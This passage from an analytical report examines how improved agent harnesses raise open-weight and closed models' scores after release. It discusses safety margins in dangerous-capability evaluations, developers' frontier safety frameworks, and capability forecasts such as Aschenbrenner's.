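More advanced features depend more on the model's abilities. Mingbird can hand parts of a task to helper agents, but only if the model first writes a plan with at least four open items. The 2B model wrote short, generic plans, so the feature never ran. Another feature cuts long command output to its last 2,500 characters and tells the model to save the full output to a file. The model's score went up on one test where it saved the file. On another test it didn't save the file and reported three error messages that were not in the log. It averaged 0.35 on that test with the feature and 1.00 without it, though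 over only three runs each.

A simpler harness does not always suit a weaker model. mini-SWE-agent is the simplest of the five harnesses in the second study, yet 69% of its runs produced none of the required files, compared with 6% for Mingbird. mini-SWE-agent relies on the model to use a command line correctly. A weak model needs a harness that depends little on the model's skill and corrects many of its mistakes, which may take more code.

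Models above about 20 billion parameters can usually operate a harness but may still do the task badly. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), one DeepSeek model finished nearly every run with a result the grader could score, whichever harness it used, but its best average success rate was 36%. For small coding models, the choice of harness can still determine whether they succeed. *Pairing Matters* (2026) tested three of them with six open-source harnesses. Wang and Huang report that one model's success rate differed by up to 44 points depending on the harness. But the researchers allowed at least one harness only a single candidate patch and left out its internal tests, so part of this difference may come from weakening that harness.

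### The cost of copying a gain

Copying a harness can take minutes, and adding an editing tool like the one in the Qwen test might take an afternoon. Building a harness from scratch takes much longer. Mingbird has about 12,000 lines of code and 628 automated tests, and its developers still found serious faults. One safety rule, meant to stop the model from formatting a disk, blocked every Python script that contained the word "format".

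Running costs are low for open-weight models. In September 2026, the benchmarking company Vals AI ran many models in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Score (%) | Tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0 | 1,090,000 | $1.29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.4 | 764,000 | $0.10 |
| GLM 5.3 | 95.4 | 958,000 | $0.34 |

At these prices, testing 40 candidate harnesses on 80 tasks each would cost about $320 with DeepSeek, $1,100 with GLM and $4,100 with Opus, plus the cost of the model that writes the candidates. An individual could afford the DeepSeek test, and a small company could afford any of the three.

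Hardware limits people who want to run a model privately. A compressed copy of Wang and Huang's 35B model takes up 22.6 GB, which a well-equipped home computer can hold. In *Local Open-Weight LLMs in Coding Harnesses*, Raschka measured about 40 tokens per second from models with around 30 billion parameters on a Mac or a small desktop AI computer. Qwen 3.6-flash, running in Hermes Agent, generated about 21,000 tokens per task on Claw-SWE-Bench. At the speed Raschka measured, generating that many tokens would take about nine minutes, not counting the time to read the input, and 40 attempts at one task would take almost six hours. Repeated sampling is therefore much less practical at home than a better tool or a check on the output.

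Larger models need data-centre hardware. imec's *Does your harness* used four NVIDIA H200 chips to run GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller version of GLM 5.3. Most people would instead pay a hosting company for access. A host can refuse a customer, but since the weights are public, the customer can look for another host.

### The lag behind closed models

The best open-weight models were a few months behind the best closed ones on coding in mid-2026. In August, the web framework project Ruby on Rails (2026) reported that GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 each completed 50 of 63 test runs, while Opus 5 completed 58. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 sometime between mid-April and early June, so GLM 5.3 matched it two to four months after its release. This estimate is loose because a difference of four or five runs out of 63 could easily be chance.

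On Google's test of Android programming, Claude Fable 5 scored 84.5 and GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model, scored 72.2 (Android Developers Blog, July 2026). On SWE-bench Pro, Fable 5 scored 80.0% and GLM-5.2 scored 62.1% (LLM Stats, *SWE-Bench Pro*), but developers reported these scores themselves, so the harnesses differ. The results from Vals AI suggest almost no gap, but scores above 95% on a benchmark with so many flawed tasks probably reflect some memorised answers.

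Leaked solutions in a test can also exaggerate the gap. Zheng and colleagues found that many of their test environments contained the developers' later fixes. Removing the fixes lowered the closed model Claude Opus 4.7's score by 8 points and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2.

A better harness narrows the gap between open-weight and closed models only if it helps the open-weight model more, since the closed model can use it too. Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that this happens when the original harness is poor. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash led Qwen 3.6-flash by 33 points in GenericAgent, the poor harness, but by 19 in both of the good ones, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent. On long, open-ended work, a better harness can widen the gap instead. Hu and colleagues found that a fuller harness mainly helped the newest models to rebuild whole programs. So there is little reason to expect better harnesses to close the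 gap in general.

For misuse, the gap between open-weight and closed models may matter less than when an open-weight model first becomes good enough for a particular harmful task, such as part of a cyberattack. A better harness can make that happen sooner, even if closed models improve just as much. Defenders can run stronger models in the same harness, but that protects only the organisations that do so.

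## Safety margins for gains made after an evaluation

Developers usually test a model for dangerous abilities around its release, but people keep building harnesses for it afterwards. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 50% or more on a test of hacking ability. A model that scores 45% doesn't need them. If a better harness later adds eight points, the same weights score 53%, and the model is already in use without the safeguards.

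A developer can reduce this risk before release by adding a margin to the measured score and by testing with a larger token budget. After release, it can repeat the tests and monitor how people use the model. These later steps reveal a problem only once it exists, so they help most when the developer can still restrict access.

### METR's 2024 protocol

METR (2024) published an example protocol for testing whether a model could do serious harm by acting on its own. METR designed it for a small team with about a month and a few million dollars. The procedure is as follows:

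1. Improve the agent on practice tasks through fine-tuning, prompting and changes to the harness, until another team could not quickly and predictably do better.
2. Run it on separate test tasks. If the 95% confidence interval includes the danger threshold, run more tests or treat the model as above the threshold.
3. Combine the results into one number, a time horizon.
4. Adjust that number for gains that someone might make later.
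5. Compare the adjusted number with the thresholds for storing the weights, using the model internally, releasing it or training a stronger version.

For step 3, METR sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person. Each level covers tasks four times as long as the one before, from a few minutes up to 256 hours. L is the sum of the success rates at all levels, and the time horizon is 4ᴸ / 60 hours. A model with success rates of 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% on the first five levels, and zero on the last two, has L = 3.34 and a horizon of 1.7 hours. Raising L by 0.5 doubles the horizon, so a developer can express a margin as a multiple of task length.

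The adjustment in step 4 depends on the decision being made. A developer that plans to publish the weights has to allow for other people's fine-tuning as well as their harnesses. METR didn't recommend a size for the adjustment. It suggested only that a model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even after a fourfold increase in scale. That rule is little help with current models, whose horizons are far longer.

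METR thought a month of unsuccessful attempts to improve the agent was moderately good evidence that nobody else would get huge gains without a large effort. But the team might have missed a simple trick, or general progress on agents might later make the improvement easy.

### Larger token budgets

An attacker may be willing to spend more on a task than the tester did. METR's protocol therefore sets each task's budget at no less than twice the cost of the human labour the agent would replace. For tasks where a single success would be enough to cause harm, METR suggested about ten times the usual budget, which the agent could divide between one long attempt and many short ones.

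This rule now allows very large token budgets. If an eight-hour task would cost $800 in human labour, the model's budget is at least $1,600. At the price Vals AI paid for Claude Opus 5 in September 2026, that buys about 1.35 billion tokens, roughly 40 times the 32 million METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025.

Whether extra tokens matter depends on the agent and the task. METR's GPT-4 agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has found that success rates on hacking tasks rise with larger token budgets. If a score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is only a lower limit on what the agent can do. Testing with a larger budget leaves fewer later gains for the safety margin to cover.

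### SaferAI's projection

To choose a margin, a developer needs some idea of how fast later gains accumulate. Eli and Joel tried to estimate this for SaferAI, an AI risk assessment organisation. They wanted to know how much a model might improve after its developer published the weights or someone stole them.

They took 19 techniques published between 2020 and 2023, mostly from Davidson and colleagues' study, and estimated a compute-equivalent gain for each. They then lowered many of the estimates to represent an "average task". For example, they estimated the gain from letting a model browse the web at 20 for question answering, but lowered it to 8 because browsing helped less with other work.

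The next problem was overlap, since two techniques may fix the same weakness. Within each of five types of technique, Eli and Joel guessed how much each new one added to the earlier ones. To combine the types, they counted the largest gain in full, raised the second largest to the power 0.6, the third to the power 0.6², and so on. Their final totals for the five types give

169 × 161^0.6 × 45^0.36 × 44^0.216 × 16^0.13 ≈ 45,000

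or about 4.7 powers of ten. Few-shot prompting alone had given a gain of 26, or 1.4 powers of ten, in May 2020. Their fitted trend over the whole period was about one power of ten a year.

The result depends heavily on the value 0.6, which Eli and Joel chose partly by intuition. A value of 0.3 lowers the trend to 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, and a value of 0.8 raises it to 1.6. They had little evidence to narrow this range. On the HotpotQA questions, the gains from two agent methods, ReAct and the later LATS, multiplied in full, although Eli and Joel had expected LATS to make ReAct redundant.

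Early versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks planned for a sixfold increase in effective compute between tests. By a rough calculation, techniques applied after training that raise effective compute tenfold a year would use up this margin in about nine months, even with no further training. Across the full range of estimated rates, the margin would last between 6 and 16 months.

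Eli and Joel warn readers not to take the trend too seriously. The techniques were tested on many different models, but the question is how far a single model can improve, and gains on one model should eventually slow. They doubt, for instance, that any such technique could make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. Newer techniques also tended to use more computing power, which inflates the trend, but Eli and Joel missed some techniques that would have raised it. They guess that these errors roughly cancel out.

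The projection also covers more than harnesses, because it includes fine-tuning and allows up to 100 times the running cost. By their own figures, two of the techniques exceed that limit. Eli and Joel recommend replacing the whole approach with experiments that apply combinations of techniques to a fixed model and measure its dangerous abilities directly.

### Why an average gain is a poor margin

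A ten-point margin would have narrowly covered METR's result with GPT-4, whose score rose from 30% to 38% as METR improved the harness. The 95% interval for the higher score extended to 44%, which is beyond the margin. A ten-point margin would not have covered a rise from 30% to nearly 100%, like the one reported for Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3, although those two scores came from different sets of games.

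Past gains are hard to use for setting a safety margin because most are small and a few are huge. Suppose 200 models have scores spread evenly from 0 to 50 on a test with a danger threshold of 50. Later harnesses add 5 points to 95% of the models and 60 points to the other 5%, regardless of initial score. The average gain is just under 8 points, close to METR's result, and 29 models eventually reach the threshold.

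| Margin (points) | Models flagged | Correctly flagged | False alarms | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 40 | 21 | 19 | 8 |
| 50 | 200 | 29 | 171 | 0 |

The ten-point margin is larger than the average gain but still misses eight of the ten models that improve by 60 points. Doubling the margin from 5 to 10 points catches only one more dangerous model and adds 19 false alarms. To catch them all, the developer has to flag every model, which makes the test pointless. In practice, nobody knows in advance what share of models will make a large gain or how large it will be.

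A wide margin is practical only if false alarms don't lead to expensive measures. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before releasing a model with "High" capability. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Doing this for 171 harmless models would be extremely expensive. METR's protocol suggests a milder first response, pausing to build better tests. METR aimed to keep each evaluation to a month and under $2 million. A developer could therefore use a wide margin to decide which models need more testing and a narrower one to decide which need costly safeguards.

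Another option is for the developer to act whenever it cannot rule out a dangerous capability, so that it doesn't need to predict the size of a later gain. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its unreleased Astra model. But this approach flags more models as they improve. By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) found it hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It had therefore committed to writing a report on sabotage risk for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

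### What current frameworks require

None of the three companies gives a numerical margin for later harness gains in its main rules on evaluation. OpenAI has the most specific rules on elicitation. It aims to test with the highest settings, the best available harnesses and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If it will release the weights, it also aims to include fine-tuning. It treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", monitors new techniques, and reassesses its evaluations "as needed". These rules date from April 2025. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

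Google DeepMind builds its margin into "alert thresholds", which it sets to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), in force since April, testers try to assess the systems that people will probably build with the model, using appropriate harnesses and computing budgets. The company acknowledges that outsiders may work much harder than its testers to draw out a model's abilities, and concludes that evaluations must be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect others to try much harder than its own staff.

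The rules on when to retest have become less mechanical. In version 1.0 of its safety framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Now it makes a full assessment before a new model's first release. It repeats the assessment for a later version that is substantially more capable if the increase could undermine the earlier safety case. It may also test more often or change the alert thresholds if progress is too fast for the existing buffer.

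Anthropic's experience shows how fixed testing intervals can lead to rushed evaluations. Its first policy required tests every three months. In 2024 it finished one round three days late because its staff were still improving their elicitation, and it then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushing. Some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as step-by-step prompting or choosing the best of several answers, though Anthropic thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. It also found that it couldn't confidently predict whether a sixfold increase in compute would bring a model to a threshold.

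Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, replaces this system with a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model Anthropic offers to the public, including older ones, which gives the company a regular occasion to reconsider models whose harnesses have improved. The policy requires an analysis between reports when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model. It has no such rule for a better harness on an existing model, and its main text doesn't specify how hard testers must try to draw out a model's abilities. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the added transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

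The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is stricter about elicitation. Signing it is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that match what likely attackers could do. The code's examples include changes to the harness, tools, prompts, fine-tuning and the computing power available during a test. According to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must also set out in advance what will trigger an evaluation, and the code covers monitoring after release.

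"State of the art" is a standard that changes as techniques improve, so it suits a problem caused by new ones. But it applies when a company runs a test, so it doesn't by itself determine when the company must test again.

The AVO result on ARC-AGI-3 is useful for comparing these rules because NVIDIA announced it four weeks after the release of Opus 5, and the weights had not changed. If a similar jump occurred on a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's framework would require a reassessment only if the company judged one necessary. Google DeepMind's main trigger, a more capable version of the model, would not apply, though the company could choose to test again. Anthropic would have to cover the model in its next Risk Report, which might be months away. Requiring new tests whenever a public harness beat the developer's own score by a set amount would close this gap. It would add little work,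 since most such announcements would concern abilities that pose no danger.

### Monitoring after release

Companies can also learn about new abilities from how people use a model. Google DeepMind uses monitoring after release to improve its tests and its response to incidents. Such monitoring can reveal a successful technique that the company's testers never thought of, but perhaps only after someone has used it to do harm.

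Monitoring works best for hosted models. With an open-weight model, the developer can still follow published harnesses and repeat its tests, but it can't see private use or withdraw access. The margin at release therefore has to cover every later improvement for as long as people keep using the weights. At SaferAI's central rate, three years of gains would be equivalent to multiplying training compute by a thousand, though that rate is unlikely to last that long for a single model.

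## What later gains mean for capability forecasts

A forecast usually covers a series of models, whereas a safety margin concerns only one. If every model gains about the same amount after release, a trend line through release-day scores is too low but has the right slope. Better harnesses change the slope only if the gains grow or shrink from one model to the next.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

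The best-known forecast to include such gains is Aschenbrenner's, published in June 2024. He estimated that training compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year and that better algorithms added about another half, which together multiply effective compute by about ten each year. He expected further gains from "unhobbling", which includes better scaffolding, but did not give a separate number for them.

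Over the four years from GPT-4 to the end of 2027, these rates give growth of four powers of ten. Aschenbrenner's best guess was five, partly because he thought compute alone might grow by three. Five is about the same as the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he put at 4.5 to 6 powers of ten. Unhobbling turned raw text predictors into chatbots during that earlier period, and he expected it to turn chatbots into agents by the end of 2027.

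Situational Awareness' *I. From GPT-4 to AGI* lists six kinds of unhobbling, only some of which leave the weights alone:

| Method | Example in the essay | Needs new weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | Raters liked a small model as much as one over 100 times larger | Yes |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Worth over 10 times the effective compute on mathematics | No |
| Harnesses | GPT-4 solved about 2% of SWE-bench, and 14–23% in the coding agent Devin | No |
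| Tools | ChatGPT could browse the web and run code | Not always |
| Longer contexts | From 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to over a million in Gemini 1.5 Pro | Usually |
| Further training after release | GPT-4 rose from about 40% to 50% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions | Yes |

Models would need three more abilities to complete the change to agents: reading a company's documents and messages as a new employee does, operating a computer, and working on one problem for much longer. Longer work was potentially the largest gain. Aschenbrenner estimated that going from hundreds of tokens of reasoning to millions would give a model the equivalent of months to think instead of minutes. A 2021 experiment with the board game Hex had found that about 16 times as much computing during play could replace a tenfold increase in training. At a similar rate, 10,000 times as much thinking would replace about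 a 1,000-fold increase in training, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

Later measurements only partly support that rate. Ruiloba Portilla's results on science questions come close to it, but Epoch AI's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet imply a much worse one. Scores also level off after a certain number of tokens, so forecasters can't assume the rate holds across four orders of magnitude.

### How the forecast has fared

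Most of the technical predictions in Aschenbrenner's essay have been accurate. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a review on a personal blog, checked the essay's forecasts against events up to May 2026. The essay described reasoning models before any such product existed, and OpenAI released its first one within months. Aschenbrenner also expected models to master GPQA within a generation or two. The best score he knew of at the time was about 60%, and by May 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 94.3%. His political predictions were much less accurate. He expected the US government to absorb the leading AI companies into a national project and to tighten controls on chip exports, but the companies stayed private and the government loosened the controls.

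The change from chatbots to agents has largely happened in programming and mathematics, where systems such as NVIDIA's AVO and PSI's prover can work on one project for days. The essay also made a broader prediction that by the end of 2027, an AI "drop-in remote worker" would be able to do nearly any job done at a computer.

Aschenbrenner also thought it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Other forecasters have moved towards that date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They roughly mean AI so good that a company would rather rely only on its AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers without AI. As recently as August, the most bullish of the group gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their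 forecast after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

These successes are little evidence of what harnesses alone contribute. Much of the improvement came from training, which Aschenbrenner also counted as unhobbling, so his forecast could be right even if harnesses had added almost nothing to fixed models.

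### Objections to unhobbling as a category

Critics objected in 2024 that nobody could measure unhobbling. The essay's main chart shows growth in effective compute and leaves out unhobbling, although the essay's conclusion about agents depends on both. Critics also said it was unclear whether the powers of ten referred to computing operations, efficiency or ability. They agreed that better prompts and harnesses clearly help, but said this was no reason to expect the gains to keep growing exponentially.

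A related complaint was that the idea protects the forecast from counterexamples. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. If GPT-4 failed at a task that any such student could do, a defender could answer that it had the ability but was hobbled. The comparison would then describe an imagined GPT-4 instead of the real one.

One reply was that the unit is clear even if the estimates are rough. "Unmeasurable" is too strong, because Davidson and colleagues had already estimated compute-equivalent gains for such techniques. But Aschenbrenner didn't use that measure to estimate a yearly rate for unhobbling. He wrote that the category was the hardest to quantify, and judged only that the gains were at least roughly as large as those from compute and from algorithms. The complaint about counterexamples is stronger, because a claim that a model has hidden ability can be tested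 only if it specifies the kind of harness, the budget and a date by which someone should have succeeded.

The categories also overlap. Aschenbrenner treats unhobbling as a second kind of algorithmic progress, which opens up new uses for a model instead of making the underlying model cheaper to train. To illustrate algorithmic efficiency, he calculated that the cost of scoring about 50% on the MATH benchmark fell nearly a thousandfold in under two years. He compared Minerva, which answered each problem 64 times and submitted the most common answer, with Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had been through the later training that he elsewhere calls unhobbling. Some of that drop therefore belongs in both categories, and adding them together would count it twice.

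By 2026, coding agents had closed much of the gap between chatbots and agents, helped by training as well as longer contexts. This weakened the argument of an early sceptic of the essay, who had found the gap persistently large and thought longer contexts had helped less than expected.

### Turning a gain into months

If effective compute grows by r powers of ten a year, a technique with a compute-equivalent gain of g is worth

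months = 12 × log₁₀(g) / r

At Aschenbrenner's combined rate of tenfold a year, a 5-fold gain equals about 8 months of progress (log₁₀ 5 ≈ 0.70 years), and a 20-fold gain equals about 16 months. A model using a technique with one of these gains would perform as well as a model released that many months later without it.

| Compute-equivalent gain | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 7 months | 4 months | 2 months |
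| 5-fold | 17 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 20-fold | 31 months | 16 months | 8 months |

The first column applies if compute grows but algorithms don't improve. The last column would apply if METR's estimate for Anthropic meant that effective compute was growing twice as fast as Aschenbrenner assumed. When progress is faster, a given harness gain is worth less time, because the next model matches it sooner.

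The 5-fold and 20-fold figures are Epoch AI's 2023 range, and converting them from compute to months does not remove their weaknesses. The lower estimates for step-by-step prompting, which come from a newer family of models, convert to only one to four months on most tests.

### Counting the same gain twice

Past benchmark scores already include gains from better harnesses, so a forecast that extends their trend already assumes further harness progress. Suppose the best published score has risen by 20 points a year, 15 from better models and 5 from better harnesses. Extending the trend predicts another 20 points next year. A forecaster who adds 5 points for harness progress predicts 25 and counts the harness gain twice.

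The addition is correct if every score in the trend comes from the same harness, because the line then rises by only 15 points a year and leaves out the other 5. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety runs every model in the same set-up on 731 tasks in four programming languages. Scores collected this way isolate progress in models better than a leaderboard does, though any single harness will suit some models more than others.

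Aschenbrenner's method avoids double counting in principle, because his trend in effective compute covers only better underlying models. Adding his allowance for unhobbling to a trend in benchmark records would count some gains twice, because those records already include gains from unhobbling.

Trends in release-day scores lie somewhere in between. Developers' own harnesses have improved greatly since GPT-4, so these trends include most harness progress, but they leave out whatever outsiders add after release. Those later gains belong in a forecast of what people will be able to do in 2028 with an open-weight model released in 2027. They matter less in a forecast of the best AI available in 2028, because a newer model will usually have overtaken the old one, even with its better harness.

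Uneven effort on harnesses can also change a trend's slope. Starace points out that forecasts based on published scores include unstated differences in harness quality. In the study that introduced its time horizons, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models it tested and did less for the others. The trend will look too steep if the tuned models are recent and too flat if they are old. METR treats the results as reasonable lower bounds, but a line through lower bounds has the right slope only if each one understates the model's capability by a similar amount.

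Starace also cites a 2026 study by Ndzomga that covered 33 harnesses and eight benchmarks. Predictions of exact scores became less accurate when the harness changed, but the models' ranking stayed fairly stable. A forecaster can therefore be more confident about which model will do better than about when any model will pass a particular score.

### Separate forecasts for weak and strong elicitation

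In 2025, Pimpale and colleagues dealt with the problem by making two forecasts, one assuming that testers made little effort to get the best out of a model (low elicitation) and one assuming that they made a lot (high elicitation). According to Starace, they reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high. Anthropic sold two models under that name, so some of the 29-point difference could come from different weights rather than more elicitation.

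They compared six ways of making the forecasts. The simplest predicted benchmark scores directly from a model's release date or training compute. Others worked in two steps, first predicting a general measure of ability, such as a model's rating in head-to-head comparisons of chatbots, and then predicting the benchmark score from that. Their forecasts for early 2026 can be compared with what Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, actually scored:

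| SWE-bench Verified | Forecast for early 2026 (%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Low elicitation | 55 | 76.8 in mini-SWE-agent |
| High elicitation | 85 | 80.9 in Anthropic's harness |
| Difference (points) | 30 | 4.1 |

The high forecast was about four points too high. The next version, Opus 4.6, averaged 80.8% over 25 trials, so the small miss was not due to one unlucky run. The low forecast was 22 points too low. mini-SWE-agent only roughly matches what Pimpale and colleagues meant by low elicitation, though it gives the model little more than a command line.

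The forecasts were wrong mainly because they assumed that weakly elicited models would stay about as far behind strongly elicited ones. Instead, developers trained their models to use tools, and a simple harness became enough for most of the benchmark's tasks. The benchmark's flawed tasks probably also contributed, since they limit how much higher a good harness can score. CAIS says developers are moving to SWE-bench Pro because of this limit.

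The two forecasts were still useful. The true scores for both kinds of harness fell between them, and extrapolating only from low-elicitation scores would have given a forecast that was much too low. The gap between the two kinds of harness might last longer on a new kind of task, for which developers have done less training.

A miss on one benchmark can also be a poor guide to the overall pace. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, predicted a mid-2025 SWE-bench Verified score that no model had reached by December. Yet Lifland and colleagues at the project calculated in November 2026 that, if METR's estimates are right, AI's speedup of AI research was about five months ahead of the scenario.

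### Old models in published studies

People who learn what AI can do from academic papers face another delay, because many papers test old models. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found 18,574 studies published between January 2022 and April 2026 that tested language models in medicine, law, education, programming, science and other applied fields. They compared the best model in each study with the best model available when its researchers ran their tests, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150.

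The median study's best model was 10.45 points behind, and the gap was growing by 4.07 points a year. For scale, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart, differ by 7.9 points. At that pace, the median study was about a year behind on the day of the tests, not counting any delay in publication. This conversion is rough because Opus is a larger class of model than Sonnet. Of the 3,868 studies dated 2026, 185 tested nothing better than GPT-3.5.

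Much of the estimate depends on an assumption about dates. Only 18.4% of the papers with available full text included test dates. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 studies that stated a date and used a model with a known score, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or about four months at the same pace. The researchers who ran these studies may also have chosen their models more carefully than most, so the typical gap could well lie between the two figures. Treating every unspecified "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5 also raised the estimate a little. When the model was instead guessed from each study's date, the gap was 9.01 points.

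These figures don't measure a scaffolding overhang, because they compare models without accounting for how researchers used them. Weak harnesses would add to the shortfall, but papers rarely include enough detail to show by how much. Only 21.2% of full papers on reasoning models specified whether reasoning was on. By the study's corrected estimate, about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the model tested.

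To illustrate how such shortfalls might combine, Gringras and Salahshoor multiplied the effects of an older model, no reasoning, a weaker harness, fewer tools and other limits, and got about 12% of what the best system could do. They warn that these effects are not independent, and that four of the factors also include a change of model. The one labelled as the harness, for example, compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This calculation, too, counts some progress more than once, so the 12% is best read as an example of the arithmetic.

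### If training stopped

If training paused, the benchmark trend would no longer apply, because new models produce most of it. Progress would then come mainly from better use of existing models, and a forecaster would have to estimate those gains directly.

Aaron Scher, who works on AI governance, argued in 2026 that nobody can put an upper limit on the capability gains that come after a model's release. As a test case, he gave the claim that a strong team could use today's best models to automate 95% of current AI research tasks, given four years and a tenth of the compute used to pretrain those models. Scher thinks most people who worry about AI would call the claim false, but he knows of no way to disprove it.

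Finding out everything one model can do would take years, and the field moves too fast for that to be a good use of anyone's time. Scher estimates that companies replace the underlying model in a little under a year and their flagship version within a few months. The tasks people care about also change every couple of years, for example from conversation to programming agents. Scher thinks the last models that researchers explored thoroughly were BERT, a language model from 2018, and ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2015, each of which thousands of people studied for years.

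A contributor to the same discussion compared this with computer chips. Chipmakers turned to multi-core processors only after the older way of making chips faster stopped working. Similarly, methods that nobody bothers with today might become worthwhile if training stopped.

One reply was that the test case is too vague to judge and might already be true on some readings. According to the same reply, if it means nearly full automation of AI research, trends and a good deal of indirect evidence could give a fairly good answer, though not easily.

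Harness studies provide some of that indirect evidence. No open harness brought GPT-4o close to later models on SWE-bench Verified, and Kim and colleagues' optimised harnesses did little to help small models answer hard questions. Both results suggest that harness gains on a fixed model run out. But programmers worked on GPT-4o for only months before moving to something better, which is the limitation Scher describes. GPT-5.6 Sol's rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 also show that a newer kind of task can leave a lot of room for improvement. The evidence therefore makes very large gains unlikely on well-studied tasks such as fixing software bugs, but it is a much weaker guide to tasks that few people have worked on.

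Scher's test case also allows far more than a better harness. A tenth of the original training compute is enough for a great deal of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and he includes methods not yet invented. He notes that reasoning models became public only in late 2024. A pause that banned this further training would leave less room for progress than one that banned only training new models from scratch.

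At the earlier rate of tenfold a year from compute and algorithms, a single 20-fold gain from better scaffolding would make up for the first 16 months of a pause. If scaffolding gains continued at SaferAI's central rate, also tenfold a year, progress would be as fast as before, but Eli and Joel doubted that any one model could improve at that rate for long.

Participants also disagreed about how hard a pause would be to enforce. One thought that a government could stop most progress by restricting money and computing power, since even the steady improvement of chips had needed increasing investment. Another answered that chips had improved much faster than spending on them had grown, so constant spending would still bring rapid gains. The second participant added that a pause would be harder to enforce if AI could improve its own software. If that self-improvement were six months away, they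 said, freezing compute might delay it to about a year away, while a delay of ten years would require cutting compute and other inputs at least tenfold.
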